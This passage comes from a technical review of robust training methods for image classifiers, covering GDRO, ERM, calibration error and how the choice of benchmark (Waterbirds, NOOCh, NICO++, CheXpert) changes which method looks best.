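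Madras and Zemel also looked for the CE-hard car photographs on which GDRO did worst compared with ERM. One was a snowy scene with a stop sign and no car. ERM gave "no car" a probability of about 63%, and GDRO gave it 2%. Madras and Zemel suggest that training on "cars without roads" pushed GDRO towards "car" because the snow looks unlike a road. They warn that robust training may encourage predictions that go against the context for no good reason.

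### Whether ERM is really well calibrated

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. For their measure of this, expected calibration error (ECE), Madras and Zemel cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The calculation sorts predictions into M bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

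ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions evaluated. Zero is perfect.

On NOOCh-CE, ERM's average ECE was 0.005 on hard photographs and 0.003 on easy ones, while GDRO's was 0.007 on hard and 0.065 on easy. CVaR had the highest values, 0.025 on hard and 0.116 on easy. Madras and Zemel call it surprising that ERM and undersampling were the best calibrated on both kinds of photograph, and that the environment methods were no better calibrated even on hard ones. They suggest that more attention to calibration might avoid some of the trade-offs between hard and easy cases.

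The ECE values for hard photographs do not fit the other published results, a problem the paper does not mention. ERM's ECE on hard car photographs is 0.017. Its error rates, 43.5% on 1,539 positives and 11.8% on 949 negatives, give an overall accuracy of about 69%. A perfectly calibrated classifier with that accuracy has an average log loss of at most 0.62, and predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.69. ERM's average log loss was 0.79. A few extremely confident errors could in principle account for the excess under the standard formula.

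They cannot do so under the two-class version of ECE described in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), which compares the predicted probability of a positive with the actual share of positives. ERM's error rates and log losses imply that its average predicted probability of a car on these photographs is at most 0.59, but 62% of them contain one, so its ECE must be at least 0.027.

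A likely explanation is that the calculation divided by the number of photographs in the whole test set instead of the number of hard ones. CVaR on cups is a good test because its log loss was between 0.65 and 0.70 on every kind of photograph, so nearly all its outputs were close to 0.5. It was right on about 88% of the hard photographs, so its ECE there should be about 0.37. The published value is 0.113, which is about 0.37 times 31%, the share of cup test photographs that are hard. The same correction raises ERM's value on hard car photographs from 0.017 to about 0.17.

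With this correction, the average ECE on hard photographs over the twelve tasks is about 0.046 for ERM, 0.044 for GDRO and 0.033 for environment reweighting. These figures are rough because the published values have only three decimals, but they show no clear advantage for ERM. Even in the uncorrected results, ERM had the highest ECE of all nine methods on hard photographs of cars and bowls. ERM keeps its advantage on easy photographs, because they make up most of the test set and the correction changes little there.

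A later test on toxic comments also found that ERM's good calibration did not extend to subgroups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured an ECE of 0.013 for ERM overall, but between 0.039 and 0.144 on comments that mentioned one of eight identity groups. Reweighting widened most of these gaps. GDRO made calibration about equally poor everywhere, with an overall ECE of 0.134. Some groups are small, one with only 83 comments, and small samples tend to inflate ECE, so ERM's gaps may be smaller than measured.

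There is better evidence that adjusting a model's outputs can partly replace robust training. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a cut-off chosen so that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. In one test on bird photographs, an ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate cut-off for each group closed most of this gap without retraining. Across eight combinations of dataset and pretrained network, the choice of training method changed how often the worst group's sets contained the correct label by up to 36 percentage points with a shared cut-off, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

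Robust training still tended to produce smaller, and so more informative, sets for the worst group. Separate cut-offs also require knowing or predicting the background of each new photograph. For the car task, that would mean detecting whether there is a road before choosing which cut-off to use.

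## How the choice of benchmark and subgroups changes the verdict

Madras and Zemel also ran the nine methods on Waterbirds, a benchmark of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Each of its four environments pairs a type of bird with a type of background, and the hard examples come from the two mismatched pairs.

In the table, worst-group error is the higher of the error rates on the two hard groups, and AUC covers both groups together.

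| Method | Worst-group error | AUC, hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.400 | 0.691 |
| Label reweighting | 0.361 | 0.657 |
| Label undersampling | 0.336 | 0.701 |
| Environment reweighting | 0.233 | 0.744 |
| Environment undersampling | 0.146 | 0.778 |
| GDRO | 0.108 | 0.929 |
| IRM | 0.127 | 0.788 |
| CVaR | 0.354 | 0.703 |
| Focal loss | 0.402 | 0.506 |

GDRO's AUC was 0.141 higher than the next-best method's, IRM. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.006 on NOOCh-CE, and it had no lead on NOOCh-Gist. Madras and Zemel infer that semi-synthetic benchmarks, which artificially combine parts of real images, may overestimate the performance of environment methods, and possibly of GDRO in particular. This comparison is their main evidence that benchmark design changes how good a method looks.

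### Whether pasted birds flatter the environment methods

GDRO's AUC gain over ERM was 0.238 on Waterbirds, 0.046 on NOOCh-CE and 0.023 on NOOCh-Gist. But ERM's AUC was much lower on Waterbirds, which left more room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the gap between ERM's AUC and a perfect score of 1 adjusts for this. On Waterbirds, GDRO closed 77% of that gap (0.238 / 0.309).

| Share of ERM's shortfall closed | Waterbirds | NOOCh-CE | NOOCh-Gist |
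|---|---|---|---|
| GDRO | 77% | 34% | 13% |
| IRM | 31% | 25% | 10% |
| Environment undersampling | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Environment reweighting | 17% | 30% | 13% |

The order stays the same for three of the four methods. Environment reweighting did better on NOOCh-CE than on Waterbirds, so the evidence that Waterbirds overstates the performance of environment methods in general is weaker than the evidence that it overstates GDRO's. GDRO's 77% on Waterbirds is higher than its share on any of the twelve NOOCh-CE tasks, which ranged from 58% for boats to −35% for cups, where it did worse than ERM.

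IRM's AUC on Waterbirds looks low given its error rates. IRM misclassified at most 12.7% of either hard group, which guarantees an AUC of at least 0.873 × 0.873, or about 0.76, and would normally give about 0.95 (assuming that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width). The published value is 0.788, close to the minimum. Either IRM's mistakes had more confident scores than most of its correct answers, or the error and the AUC come from different models. GDRO led IRM by only 0.019 on worst-group error, so its large lead on AUC calls for some caution.

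The benchmarks still differ when judged by worst-group error. On Waterbirds, label reweighting barely helped, while GDRO cut ERM's error by 73%. On NOOCh-CE, the comparable measure is the error on hard positives, on which label reweighting came close to GDRO. It did so without any information about surroundings, because a general shift towards "yes" also lowers this error.

The order of the methods varies much less across the benchmarks than the size of the differences between them. Ranking the nine methods by average AUC gives nearly the same list each time, with GDRO first (tied with environment reweighting on the gist sets), the four environment methods in the top four places, CVaR fifth and focal loss last. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, is 0.96 between the two NOOCh sets and about 0.90 between each of them and Waterbirds. Choosing by average score would have led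 to GDRO on any of the three, but the choice of benchmark mattered more for deciding whether GDRO's gains justified its worse performance on easy photographs.

Madras and Zemel attribute the shrinking gains to how well the environments match each set of hard examples. On Waterbirds the match is exact, because the hard examples are two of the four environments. On NOOCh-CE it is partial, because the environments use only an object's strongest cue. For example, an image of a surfboard with a large sky but no sea belongs to the environment "surfboard without sea", but it is not a hard positive because sky is also a cue. On NOOCh-Gist there is no direct match.

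The comparison between the two NOOCh sets is better evidence for this explanation than the comparison with Waterbirds. Both NOOCh sets use the same natural photographs, tasks and environments, so pasting cannot explain why GDRO's gain halved when only the criterion changed. On the gist sets, GDRO did worse than ERM for fire hydrants (0.823 against 0.840) and surfboards (0.882 against 0.913). Waterbirds also differs from NOOCh in other ways. It has about one-eighteenth as many training images, every image contains a bird, and its designers chose how strongly birds and backgrounds are correlated. A single dataset cannot show which of these differences matters, and a semi-synthetic benchmark whose environments matched its hard examples poorly might show no advantage for GDRO.

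### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

With more methods and datasets, even the ranking of methods changes between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) uses scores published by Yang and colleagues. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of animals, plants and everyday objects in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Those on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, were only mildly correlated.

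A likely reason is that the datasets contain different problems. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation between label and background. They list no spurious correlation for NICO++, where some settings are rare and some combinations of object and setting are missing from the training data. A method that stops a network from relying on the background may not help with those missing combinations.

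Bell and colleagues then tested 22 methods themselves and proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- ERM failure: ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks and disagrees with dissimilar ones.

The last condition needs a measure of similarity. Theirs is a statistic K, which compares an ERM model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

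K = log P(Y | X, M_RW) − log P(Y | X, M_ERM)

X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group, M_RW is the reweighted model, and M_ERM is the ordinary one. K is therefore how much reweighting lowers the log loss on that group. A high K means that the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty.

K should reflect how often the cue accompanies the label, how easily a model can learn the cue, and how hard the intended task is. The CE rule combines similar factors, but it uses area to judge how extractable a cue is, whereas K depends on what a particular network learns. When Bell and colleagues covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with visual noise, K fell, although the backgrounds were as large as before. K rose when they covered the birds with noise.

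For each benchmark, Madras and Zemel measured how quickly its agreement with the other benchmarks fell as the difference in K grew. The last column below gives this rate, and higher is better. Spread is the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
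| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, a control with no usable spurious cue. They conclude that ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, meets none of the conditions, and that MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, lacks convergent validity.

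Both verdicts are less certain than they seem. The version of ImageNetBG that Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so its groups are just object classes, and a small spread between classes does not show that backgrounds are harmless. The MultiNLI verdict relies on K. Bell and colleagues write that K values from text models and image models are not comparable, but CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in their collection. One comparison is not enough to calculate a rate of decline, so MultiNLI's score must also depend on comparisons with image benchmarks.

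Bell and colleagues' position is closer to that of Madras and Zemel than the word "invalid" suggests. Madras and Zemel expect benchmarks with different criteria to give different measurements, and convergent validity also allows dissimilar benchmarks to disagree. But Bell and colleagues want to measure one specific thing, the ability to overcome a spurious correlation, and a benchmark can fail to measure that while still measuring something useful. They say they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its designers did not intend.

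K would be hard to interpret on NOOCh-Gist. Reweighting by the available environments helped little on its photographs, which would tend to give a low K. That could mean either that misleading context was not the main difficulty or that the environments recorded the wrong context. Bell and colleagues found that K became worse at detecting the correlation in Waterbirds when they randomly changed some of the background labels.

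Bell and colleagues recommend computing a new dataset's K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On six of the eight datasets tested, this beat GDRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The average gain was only about 0.35 percentage points, because large losses on one dataset cancelled much of the benefit. In their own tests, a method called LISA did best on Waterbirds instead of DFR, so the best method can change even when the benchmark stays the same. GDRO was one of a handful of methods, including simple reweighting and resampling, that had consistently high worst-group accuracy.

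### Training for the wrong groups

Choosing environments for training raises the same problem as choosing a criterion for testing. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* that GDRO can harm a group its designers left out. ERM has the lowest average loss over the whole population, so no other model can beat it on every group. If GDRO trained on all the groups gives a different model, at least one group normally does worse than under ERM. If the designers leave that group out, the objective no longer limits its loss. This argument shows that harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

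They tested this by hiding some of the group labels. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the methods had labels for either race or gender, and they measured accuracy on all twelve combinations of race, gender and diagnosis. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the methods had labels for mentions of one identity, and the test covered eight. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

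| Dataset and known attribute | ERM | GDRO | LEIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, race | 41.7 | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments, Black | 48.0 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| CivilComments, LGBTQ | 48.0 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| CivilComments, Muslim | 48.0 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

GDRO beat ERM by about 15 to 28 points even with incomplete groups, so the harm described in the theoretical argument did not appear in the worst group here. Much of the gain on the X-rays may have come from balancing the diagnoses. CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced classes and ignores race and gender during training, reached about 71%. Other methods did worse than no mitigation. AFR, which also retrains the last layer, averaged about 38% on CivilComments against ERM's 48%, although its results varied widely between runs.

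LEIA is the researchers' own method and needs no group labels for training. It trains an ordinary model on 80% of the training data and freezes it. On the remaining 20%, it gives more weight to examples with a high loss and finds the few directions in the model's internal features along which those examples vary most. It then learns a small correction to the model's outputs using only those directions. For Waterbirds, this means adjusting at most 32 numbers. In the experiments with hidden labels, LEIA used the known groups to choose its settings, and its lead over GDRO on the X-rays was smaller than GDRO's variation between runs.

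LEIA raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 90.1% without using group labels, even to choose settings. This weakens the case that environment labels matter more than the algorithm, at least on the benchmark where those labels helped GDRO most in 2021. Gourabathina and colleagues still recommend GDRO or a similar method when complete and relevant group labels are available.

LEIA works without changing the network's internal features, from which it makes its final prediction. This fits an earlier finding by Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness*. They compared the features that different robust training methods produce and found them "practically identical". They also tried several ways of making new predictions from those features after training, and the distribution of the validation set used for this step mattered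 most. If ordinary training already extracts the useful features, much of the remaining work is deciding which examples should guide their use, which is again a choice of what counts as out of context.

A gap between groups is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, including Madras, show that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups. Suppose that, given the available information, the likelier answer is correct 90% of the time in one group and 60% in another. The best possible error rates are then 10% and 40%, and a predictor can equalize them only by doing worse on the first group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about why the groups differ, and reweighting the test data to compare similar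 cases across groups.

Their subject is fairness between groups of people, particularly in medicine, but the point also applies to hard photographs. If hard photographs more often show small or distant objects, even an ideal classifier would still do worse on them than on easy ones. Comparing photographs in which the object is equally large and visible would separate some of that difficulty from the effect of context. Waterbirds has an advantage here over natural photographs, because its designers could paste the same kinds of bird onto either background.
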